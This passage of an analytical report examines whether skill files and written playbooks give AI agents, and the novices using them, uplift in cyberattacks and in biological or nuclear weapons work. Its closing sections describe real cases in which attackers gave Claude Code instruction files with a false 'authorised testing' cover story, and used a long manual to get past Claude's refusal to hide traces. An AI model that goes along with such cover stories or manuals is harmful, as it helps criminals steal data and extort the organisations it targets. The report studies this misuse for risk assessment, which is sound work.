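Chacko and colleagues attribute the small effect to the quality of the feedback the agent received. Its tools checked that each request had the right form and returned results in a fixed structure. The same action gave the same result each time, and the agent could tell within seconds whether an attempt had worked. The researchers propose that such feedback corrects an agent's mistakes as it works, and therefore does much of what a skill file would otherwise do.

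An experiment could test their hypothesis. If it is right, skill files should help more when the same tools return raw, unstructured text, and less on tasks where the agent can check its progress often. Facts the agent cannot get from its tools, such as an organisation's conventions, should remain useful even when feedback is good, and advice that contradicts the feedback should do harm.

The idea fits the earlier observation that trial and error can replace a missing explanation when trials are quick and failures are visible. But the evidence Chacko and colleagues cite from other fields has weakened. In the edition of SkillsBench they cite, skill files added 51.9 points in healthcare, where feedback is poor, and 4.5 in software engineering, where it is good. In a later edition, which has different tasks and categories, the gains vary much less. Software engineering gained 11.6 points, and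 no field gained more than 28.8.

A simpler explanation is that the puzzles were too easy. The agent already solved 77.8% of them with almost no documentation, which left little room for improvement. Chacko and colleagues say they cannot rule out this ceiling effect. The fullest documentation removed 4 of the agent's 10 failures, a normalized gain of 40%. That is higher than the SkillsBench average of 25.5%, but with so few failures it could easily be luck.

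The experiment also used only one model, a strong one for its time, so it provides little evidence about weaker agents, which may be less able to use feedback. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of older models on security tasks, found that they kept issuing badly formed commands even with access to feedback that could have corrected them. A system that looked up relevant documentation and guided the model in writing its commands made fewer such mistakes. If today's weaker models still struggle to use feedback, good feedback replaces written advice only for agents capable enough to learn from it.

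### The security tasks in SkillsBench

SkillsBench contains seven cybersecurity tasks. Li and colleagues report that skill files raised the average pass rate on these tasks from 29.5% to 48.4%. This gain of 18.9 points is slightly larger than the average gain across all fields.

The security tasks that Li and colleagues discuss are defensive, so their results are not evidence that skill files help agents attack systems. The tasks include detecting an intrusion in network records, auditing the outside packages that a program relies on, monitoring network traffic and repairing a known flaw.

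Seven tasks are also too few for a general conclusion, and Li and colleagues call the figure descriptive. The pass rate rose from zero to 81.5% on the intrusion task and from 1.9% to 61.1% on the package audit. If both tasks are among the seven, as their subjects suggest, they account for the whole average gain. The files for traffic monitoring and for repairing a flaw slightly lowered the pass rate.

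### Describing an attack and carrying it out

An agent given a playbook still has to carry out its instructions. Patel and Almaiah (2026), in *PentestChain*, describe a "knowledge-execution gap" in which small and medium-sized models explain an attack correctly and then fail to carry it out. They present this as a recurring finding and credit it to Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*. That seems to be the wrong source, because Happe and Cito reviewed how 19 papers had tested attacking agents and did not test any models themselves. They note that only about a quarter of the papers included a model small enough to run on a desktop computer, so they had little evidence about weak models to review.

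*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Two of the researchers read the logs of 200 failed attempts by five systems and classified the causes. In 42% of the failures, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge about using one. Typically it stated the right approach and then got the commands wrong. In the other 58%, the agent had already shown that it could use its tools, but it forgot something it had discovered, committed too early to one line of attack, or kept gathering information without acting on it.

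Written documentation should help with the first kind of failure. Deng and colleagues tested this by giving a system running GPT-4o the missing instructions for its tools, and its completion rate on 104 web security tasks rose from 27% to 38%. With the newer GPT-5 and no added documentation, the same system reached 42%, so the instructions helped almost three quarters as much as the newer model did.

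Even so, the instructions removed only about 15% of the failures on these web tasks, raising the success rate from 27% to 38%, while Deng and colleagues attribute 68% of the failures to missing tools and knowledge. The instructions did not supply missing tools, which explains some of the difference. Agents probably also often make mistakes in following the right instructions.

Documentation helps less on longer tasks. Deng and colleagues used a simulated company network in which a successful attack takes five to ten connected steps, and 79% of failures there were of the second kind and persisted when the tools improved. Adding a component to the harness that estimates the difficulty of each line of attack and abandons unpromising ones cut the rate of these failures from 58% to 27%. A playbook could contain similar advice, but the agent would have to remember to apply it at the right time,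 which these agents were bad at.

eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026*, a report on a conference talk, describes the same pattern. Models often named the right flaw and the right kind of attack but failed through small errors, for example by repeatedly targeting the wrong machine after identifying the correct one.

Patel and Almaiah deal with the gap by having ordinary program code carry out the attack, so a 7-billion-parameter model only has to help with tasks such as labelling and ranking. The functions that Guo and colleagues derived from GPT-4o's work on household chores helped a small model in the same way. Patel and Almaiah mostly targeted old systems that are deliberately easy to break into, and they describe their claims about their own system's ability as projections until they have run standard tests.

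Other studies seem to find the opposite gap, in which agents can carry out an attack but cannot find the flaw. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested agents on 70 deliberately vulnerable web systems. In 51 instances, an agent failed to identify the flaw but exploited it once the researchers supplied the correct information. Access to a store of verified practical knowledge also consistently improved the agents' results.

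The two findings are compatible if different agents get stuck at different stages. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), ten models tried to exploit 15 known flaws. Only GPT-4, then the strongest of them, succeeded, and it needed written descriptions of the flaws. The other models failed even with these descriptions. A description is therefore most useful to an agent that can already act on it. A weaker agent also needs help carrying out the attack, which text provides less reliably.

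### Why the results differ

These experiments used different agents, tasks and measures of success, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results. The table shows one result from each experiment. For the audits, the result comes from the 27-billion-parameter model with GLM-5.1's playbook, and for the puzzles, it comes from the agent with the fullest documentation.

| Experiment | Agent | Without the text (%) | With the text (%) | Lift (points) | Normalized gain (%) | Factor |
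|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, finding known flaws | Qwen3.6-27B | 2.4 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Deng and colleagues, web security tasks | One system, apparently with GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 11 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Li and colleagues, seven security tasks | Average of 18 agents | 29.5 | 48.4 | 18.9 | 27 | 1.6 |
| Chacko and colleagues, puzzles | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 8.9 | 40 | 1.1 |

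The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. EvoHunt has the largest effect as a factor, because its agents started near zero, but the smallest as a normalized gain, and the reverse is true of the puzzle experiment. In EvoHunt, playbooks nearly tripled a weak agent's success but left about 96% of its failures in place.

The high starting score and the small number of runs are enough to explain why the puzzle experiment found no significant effect. The feedback hypothesis may still be right, but it isn't needed to explain this result.

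The type of task probably matters too. A puzzle has a flaw that the agent is meant to find, and obtaining the secret text proves that it has succeeded. An agent auditing an ordinary program gets no such confirmation that it is looking in the right part of the code, so written advice on where to look and when to continue probably helps it more.

EvoHunt offers a partial check on this idea, because an audit involves both searching for flaws, which provides poor feedback, and demonstrating them, which provides good feedback. If feedback replaces advice, a playbook should improve the search more than the demonstration. GLM-5.1's playbook fit this pattern, giving the 27-billion-parameter model 15 more matches but only 7 more exploits, and the smaller model 13 more matches but only 3 more exploits. GPT-5.4's playbook did not fit it for the 27-billion-parameter model, which gained 10 matches and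 9 exploits. That playbook requires demonstrations, so the difference may come from the playbooks' instructions rather than from feedback.

Agent strength is the hardest factor to isolate, because the strong agent was given easy puzzles and the weak agents were given difficult audits. Still, the evidence suggests that a good playbook helps weaker agents find more flaws. How much it helps them produce working exploits is much less clear, and the smallest model gained little or nothing on that task.

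### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Chacko and colleagues propose testing agents on a larger and harder set of security tasks while varying the feedback and the documentation independently. Each agent would get structured tool results in some runs and raw text in others, with and without skill files. This experiment would test the feedback hypothesis directly, but it would need two additions to answer the question about weaker agents.

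One experiment would test a strong and a weak model, with tasks chosen for each so that both pass about half their runs without help and neither starts near zero or the maximum score. If the files helped the two models equally, the differences between earlier studies would probably be due to their starting scores. If the files still helped one model more, the agent's strength would matter apart from its starting score. If the files helped both models more when feedback was poor, that would support the feedback hypothesis.

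The other addition is a control file of irrelevant text, the same length as the playbook, because none of these experiments shows how much of the gain comes from the playbook's content. It would also help to score finding a flaw separately from exploiting one that the researchers have already described, since a playbook may improve only one of these skills.

An experiment with two models, two kinds of feedback and three kinds of text (none, irrelevant and useful) would have 12 conditions. If runs are independent, each condition would need about 780 of them to reliably detect that a file improves results by 10 points more with poor feedback than with good feedback. The total is about 9,400 runs, almost exactly as many as Li and colleagues ran for SkillsBench.

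## Does written knowledge carry over to biological and nuclear weapons

A security agent works entirely on a computer and often learns within minutes whether an attempt succeeded. To make a biological or nuclear weapon, someone has to obtain physical materials, handle them and wait for results. Studies of past weapons programmes suggest that this work takes know-how that written documents did not contain.

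### Nuclear know-how that can be lost

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They hold that weapons design depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. If testing stopped and the experienced designers retired without successors, a later generation would have to rediscover much of that knowledge, even if it had the documents. In that limited sense, the world could uninvent nuclear weapons. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) also counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one thing that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

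Part of the evidence is that leading physicists badly underestimated the work needed to build the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists understood the basic idea from the start, and much of the extra work was practical engineering that they had not foreseen.

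MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers. By the late 1980s these designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs only approximated reality. They considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured result, and they relied on experience to decide which outputs to trust. A newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put the craft into a classified textbook and failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

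The spread of nuclear weapons is a more direct test of how much documents help. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. Building a copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original project, and the team's leader recalled that they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain's programme took five years, even though it had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom helped write a manual from memory. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and needed several years to master it.

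MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. Nearly every country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which usually took far more people and money than the design, so the length of a programme does not show how hard the design was. Many of the designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, although colleagues who favoured a ban agreed that it was important. The designers had also worked on highly refined weapons, and simpler ones leave more room for error.

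The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with the argument. The Soviet, French and Chinese teams succeeded without extensive personal contact with anyone who had designed a working weapon. Livermore, the second American laboratory, had access to Los Alamos's documents but failed in its first two tests, though it had deliberately chosen a different design.

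The record therefore suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge probably delays a weapons programme but is unlikely to stop it. Dennis reaches this conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a journal of the American intelligence services. A programme without tacit knowledge is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Later programmes also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. It is still disputed whether a small group that had somehow obtained nuclear material could make a crude weapon, and weapons designers have taken both sides.

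### Biological programmes with good recruits

Nuclear material is scarce, but much of the equipment for biological work has ordinary civilian uses. Many officials have concluded that biological weapons are easy to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) disputes this in *Barriers to bioweapons*, arguing that information and expertise do not guarantee success because a programme also depends on intangible factors.

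Her evidence includes interviews with people who worked in the American and Soviet programmes, from technicians to managers. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet facility that recruited leading civilian researchers in the 1970s. Specialists from another weapons facility trained them, but they still needed about five years to learn the new work. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

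Her 2014 book compares those two programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites and teams. The cult lost know-how when it moved its operation. The book also shows how little of a research project fits into a publication. One eight-page virology article, which critics feared would teach terrorists, came from a large team that had spent ten years preparing and four years on the research.

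Laboratory skill is only part of the explanation. The book also considers how a programme organises its teams, whether managers rule by trust or fear, how secrecy limits contact, and how much political leaders support the programme. Kathleen Vogel has studied how analysts assess biological threats. In Egert's summary, she argues that analysts favour technical factors and neglect the social conditions around them.

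One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews shows how experts underrate the difficulty of making a weapon. She asked a former Soviet scientist whether a terrorist group could make a particular weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then had him go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American scientists did the same. The surgeons who left out most of their decisions when teaching similarly overlooked much of what they knew.

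These histories do not show how much difference better documents would have made, because poor management, secrecy and political interference also held the programmes back. The Soviet programme produced weapons on a very large scale despite its inefficiency, so here too enough time and resources could overcome the obstacles. The cases are also old, and Eden asks whether the book's conclusions will hold for the gene-editing tools that appeared as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing it.

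### Unwritten or impossible to write

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, which includes both knowledge that hasn't been written down and knowledge that can't be. A language model can help only with the first kind, for example by gathering advice that people recorded in scattered places and offering it when something goes wrong.

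Know-how can also be built into equipment. Dennis describes a laboratory technique that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it, and users need training on the machine rather than the inventor's skill. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge in language models, treats the ability to troubleshoot experiments as a kind of tacit knowledge that written questions can test.

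Assessments of the risk that AI models add have changed quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of its time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone, and noted that an attack requires more than information, including physical steps such as testing and release. A month later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that AI lowers some barriers for both novices and experts. It also said that key evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check this claim.

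### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers the kind of practical laboratory problems that manuals often leave out. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which include images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent language model, the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

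*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study did better than 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one, so random guessing would succeed at most about one time in 15. On the 107 questions without images, experts scored 21.1%, although they could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

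The result is strong evidence that models can give advice that people once had to get from an experienced colleague. It is weaker evidence about novices, because the questions come from experts who already know which details matter and can describe the problem in technical terms. A novice may not notice a detail that an expert would put in the question, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

### Novices working on a computer

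Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could get this help for themselves. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten with backgrounds outside science and engineering answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without the models. Participants working without the models could search the internet as usual but could not use AI.

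The study used eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and gave people up to 13 hours for the longest. Overall, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is probably an odds ratio, because the largest improvement on any single set was only about fourfold. On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have favoured the novices.

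The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices evidently missed some of the available help by asking the wrong questions or not adopting good answers. The models' safeguards did little to stop participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses.

The study has other weaknesses. Ten people produced most of the written answers, participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two of the public tests online. These problems make the exact size of the gain uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

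### Novices working in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding test in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

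The researchers set five tasks that together model a longer procedure with both legitimate and harmful uses. They gave participants the goals but no instructions, and had them choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models (%) | Internet only (%) | One-sided P value |
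|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 | 0.759 |
| First core task, all participants | 68.8 | 55.3 | 0.059 |
| First core task, regular attenders | 79.7 | 62.5 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability that people with models would do better by at least this much if the models had no effect. On the main measure, four of 77 people succeeded with models and five of 76 without. The result for regular attenders on the first task is statistically significant, but it is one of several comparisons and excludes people who dropped out, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

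So few people finished the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean language models make success less likely, to 2.62.

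The models' advantage was clearer in partial progress. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and completed the first core task about six days sooner. The models seem to have helped people start and make progress, which could matter to someone with more than eight weeks to work.

The trial also complicates the usual account of tacit knowledge. Experts had expected the first core task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, so video may replace some of what a mentor shows. Much of the trouble with the second core task involved facts that anyone could write down. The models often recommended the wrong supplies or analysed data incorrectly, and the novices did not catch these mistakes.

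Using the models more was not associated with greater success on the first task, and participants who had access to them found them less useful as the weeks passed. This may be because participants lacked the skill to get good answers or because the models could not provide them, and the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the two trials differ

Both studies relied mainly on models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Differences between the models are therefore unlikely to explain why the gain was roughly fourfold on a computer but an uncertain 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The two figures come from different measures and tasks, so they do not show exactly how much help is lost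 between the computer and the laboratory.

All of these models are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably make fewer of the factual errors that held people back on the second core task. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because they expect both the models and people's skill with them to improve. The result is best read as a baseline for mid-2025, and it is less informative about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

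A long procedure also limits what better advice can achieve. Suppose a project has five independent stages and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each, which gives a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of completing all five. Raising the chance for one stage to 90% raises the overall chance only to about 12%, while raising it to 75% for every stage raises the overall chance to about 24%. Modest help with every stage can therefore do more than excellent help with one, as long as no stage depends on something advice cannot supply, such as access to a material.

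### What a skill file could add

No published study seems to have tested whether skill files help with biological or nuclear weapons. The gains on SkillsBench and in EvoHunt's security audits don't show how much the files would help here, because in those experiments the agent that read the file also did the work. In a laboratory, the file can improve the agent's advice, but a person still has to understand that advice and carry it out by hand.

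A file of expert knowledge might help, because novices often did worse than the models they were using, and a file can guide the agent even when the novice doesn't know what to ask. A file could also correct facts that a model gets wrong. But if newer models already know those facts, the file would add little, as happened with many software tasks.

Testing such a file would be slow, because a laboratory result can take days and it may be unclear which step of a failed experiment went wrong. SkillOpt's method of trying every edit on many tasks would be impractical. Untested files can lower scores as well as raise them, so it is uncertain whether the file would help or hurt until someone measures its effect.

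A controlled trial on harmless tasks could measure it, but the trial would have to be large. If 5% of novices complete a procedure with a model alone, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% when a file is added. That is more than five times as many people per group as in the laboratory trial. Tracking progress step by step, as Hong and colleagues did, would detect smaller differences with fewer people.

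### Automated laboratories

Laboratory automation could narrow the gap between having a skill file and doing the lab work. If machines carry out each step from coded instructions, an agent can control them directly, and the file can guide the execution as well as the planning. A novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less. *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that automation and outsourcing may also make equipment and supplies easier to get, which would make knowledge a larger share of the remaining barrier.

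Past experience suggests that machines do not easily remove the need for skill. Iraq bought much of the specialised equipment and some of the software for a nuclear weapon, but by 1991, after about 15 years, it still had no finished design. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to a lack of skilled staff, though an air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the programme's likely source of material. In American weapons plants, computer-controlled machine tools still depended to some extent on machinists' skill. For similar reasons, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating new equipment as a black box that anyone can use.

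An automated laboratory differs from those machines if the agent can also set it up, notice faults and correct them, work that used to need skilled staff. The laboratory could also run many experiments at once and record the conditions of each, so a file's author would learn faster from failures. It could not make a slow biological process finish in seconds or supply materials the user cannot get. Repeating the novice trial on harmless tasks with automated equipment would show how much of the gap between performance on a computer and at the bench comes from manual work.

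## Who gains when attack knowledge is written down, and what limits its spread

In computer security, an agent that can read an attack playbook can often carry it out without any laboratory work. A playbook could therefore help someone who understands neither the method nor the target. How much it helps depends on what that person could have done without it.

### Marginal uplift

For a given person using a given agent, the marginal uplift of a file is:

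> marginal uplift = chance of success with the file − chance of success without it

This has the same form as the lift on SkillsBench, but it accounts for the person's ability as well as the agent's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" more broadly, to mean how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it. That uplift may be large even if one particular file contributes almost nothing to it.

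The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measurements. They give the chance of breaking into one practice system within a day.

| Person and agent | Without the file (%) | With the file (%) | Marginal uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, older agent | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Novice, newer agent | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Expert, older agent | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Expert, newer agent | 85 | 87 | 2 |

The file more than doubles the novice's chance of success with the older agent. But switching to the newer agent without the file adds 56 percentage points, over nine times as much as the file does. The expert gains less from the file because they already know much of what it contains.

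In practice the two gains can be closer. In Deng and colleagues' web security tests, instructions for the tools helped almost three quarters as much as a newer model did.

A small uplift per target can matter to someone with many targets. If the novice with the older agent tries 100 similar systems, the expected number of break-ins rises from 4 to 10. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers already follow this logic, because they can fail most of the time and still profit when an attempt costs almost nothing.

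The chance without the file also depends on what is already public. If ten similar playbooks are on the internet, an eleventh adds little, even though any one of them might help someone who had none.

### Manuals and tools written for people

Attackers had ready-made tools long before AI agents. Metasploit, which the security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003, is a free framework that packages exploits in a common form. Penetration testers use it to check whether known flaws put a client at risk. It also lets people run exploits they could not have written. Security professionals call attackers who depend on such tools "script kiddies".

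People have long disputed whether publishing these tools does more good than harm. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a personal blog post, defends publication, arguing that free tools help companies find badly configured systems and gaps in their monitoring. It blames break-ins on insecure systems and the people responsible for them. Both sides could be right about the effects, since a tool that helps a careful company fix a flaw can also help a criminal exploit that flaw at a careless one.

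The closest precedent for an attack playbook is the manual of Conti, a criminal group that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate published the group's training material. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research arm, translated it from Russian and concluded that it was thorough enough that even amateurs could use it to carry out destructive attacks.

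That judgement came from reading the manual, not from testing it with amateurs. The scientists who tried to build a TEA laser from documents also had texts that looked sufficient. Conti's recruits had the group's software and, unlike someone who had only downloaded the manual, could ask experienced members for help. An AI agent could now provide some of that help by explaining an instruction or carrying it out.

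Even so, a new file helps criminals only if it adds to the help they already have. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that most cybercrime already takes little skill and relies on automated tools and ready-made assets. The researchers it describes found that AI coding assistants mostly helped criminals who were already skilled.

### Attackers who gave agents instruction files

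Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. The attacker wrote their preferred methods in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code loads automatically, along with a cover story that the work was authorised security testing.

Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide", because the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. If that is right, the file mainly saved the attacker from repeating instructions and made the attacks more uniform, while much of the skill came from the model. Nobody ran the same attacks without the file, so it is unknown how much the file helped.

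In a breach of Mexican government systems between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker used a detailed written manual to get past Claude's safeguards, according to the security company Gambit. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the attacker supplied the manual after Claude objected to a request to hide traces of the work. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* reports that the manual was 1,084 lines long.

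The manual may therefore have helped by weakening the model's refusals, whether or not it taught the model anything. The operation also relied on the attacker, who sent 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, according to Hackread.

By 2026, some groups were maintaining their own skill files. Anthropic describes a group it links to Russian espionage that automated much of its work, from phishing to stealing data. The human operator stepped in mainly to edit the skills that drove these workflows. A Chinese-speaking group saved its standing instructions and target lists between sessions so agents could resume a campaign where they left off. It also kept a growing knowledge base for finding flaws and wrote a skill for preparing device manufacturers' software for analysis. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

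Attackers have also tried files that other people wrote. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that some experimented with a public skill plugin that condenses more than 85,000 reports of software flaws. Researchers submitted those reports to a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016. Google says the plugin is meant to make a model examine code as an experienced specialist would, but does not report whether it helped the attackers find anything.

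Other attackers used their own software, rather than the agent, to carry out the attack. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an operation with more than 900 successful exploits, in which Claude Code helped to develop and repair the software that did the scanning and exploitation. The investigators thought the operator's skill was somewhere between unsophisticated and top-tier.

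These cases show that attackers find instruction files useful, but not how often they use them or how much they gain. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a company can only detect misuse of its own models. In most cases, the files belonged to people who already had a working method and wanted agents to repeat it. This suggests that the files help capable attackers work faster and at larger scale more than they help novices learn a method.

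### RAND's two studies

The research organisation RAND tested more directly what less skilled people gain from AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three chains of security challenges, each covering an attack from start to finish.

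The models made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest chain, they raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains.

Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping novices get started, through basic skills and motivation, rather than making them better at carrying out attacks in general. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but this result was not significant either.

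RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only to deal with stalled processes. The human participants had been given eight hours, while the agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

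This weakens the case that a lack of written expertise holds novices back. On these challenges, the models already had the necessary knowledge or could work it out. The agents had no failures, so no file could have raised their success rate. At most, it could have saved time or part of the $20.

However, the agents used newer models and also ran commands themselves, whereas people with chatbots had to carry out the advice, as novices did in the laboratory trial. RAND's results do not show how much each difference contributed. The researchers also wrote the agents' prompts, so the retest did not measure how well novices would manage an agent.

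The challenges were easier than a real attack in some ways. The targets had no defenders to notice an intrusion and respond. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time by building on progress that a different model had made on the same system. This suggests that attackers could exploit half-repaired systems, but it also means at least one result did not start from a clean target.

Earlier evidence from security competitions suggests that experts gain more from AI than novices do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experienced participants wrote prompts with more technical detail, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Some people with little or no experience used the AI to learn as they went. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a contest with 1,078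 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

A skill file could supply some of the detail missing from novices' prompts. But the agents in RAND's retest did not need that detail, so the advantage of an expert's prompt may be shrinking on tasks as hard as those in the retest.

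### Where a file may still matter

A person may use a weaker agent because a stronger one costs too much or because the company behind it would detect the misuse. An open model avoids that supervision because anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. Written attack knowledge could matter more for open models, although EvoHunt's playbooks did not clearly help two of them produce more working exploits.

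Written knowledge may also help against specialised targets, such as an uncommon device or a company's internal software, which a model may know little about because little public text describes them. The Chinese-speaking group's skill file for handling device software suggests that skilled attackers think such files are worth writing. But the author must have the rare knowledge, and the file can become useless when the manufacturer changes the product. It is also less likely than a general guide to appear in a public library, unless someone leaks it.

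Files could also make a capable agent more reliable. Suppose, again for illustration, that a file raises the success rate of a routine step from 80% to 95%. Failures would fall by three quarters, so one person could supervise many more agents. Reliability should matter even more when defenders are watching, because a careless command can reveal the attack. RAND could not measure this benefit because its targets were passive.

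### Publishing security skills

Security companies also publish skills for legitimate attack work. In September 2026, SpecterOps, an American company that tests clients' defences, released a library that anyone can download. *Demystifying Agent Tradecraft* (Hopper, 2026) describes it as a collection of agent skills and plugins for security research. The first release includes plugins for Cobalt Strike and Outflank C2, which are commercial products for red teams, the specialists whom organisations hire to attack them as a real intruder would.

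*Red Team AI Skills* (2026), by Outflank, a company that contributed to the library, gives several reasons for publishing it. Much of this expertise is already public in blog posts, talks and free tools, but in forms agents cannot easily use. Skills let red teams automate routine work and spend more time on weaknesses specific to a client. Outside contributors can correct mistakes and document edge cases. Outflank also stresses that the skills do not replace the human operator.

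If the knowledge is already public, the library helps attackers mostly by putting it in a usable form. An attacker could ask a model to convert the same blog posts into that form, but the experiments with untested files suggest that the results would vary a lot. A library maintained by experts could save the attacker a lot of trial and error, as it does for a red team. A company can share general methods without publishing everything. Outflank, for example, is keeping the skills for its own evasion tools in a private marketplace.

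SpecterOps' *A Push Toward Transparency* (2018) makes a broader case for openness. It argues that PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows, became less attractive to attackers as their techniques became widely known and more organisations switched on its security features. This is the company's own observation, and it doesn't show how much harm attackers did in the meantime.

AI may also weaken the argument for publishing attack techniques. The Russian group's agents tested its malicious software against security products and rebuilt it until they no longer detected it. If attackers can change a technique's appearance automatically, publishing it does less to help defenders recognise it, though it should still help them fix the underlying weakness.

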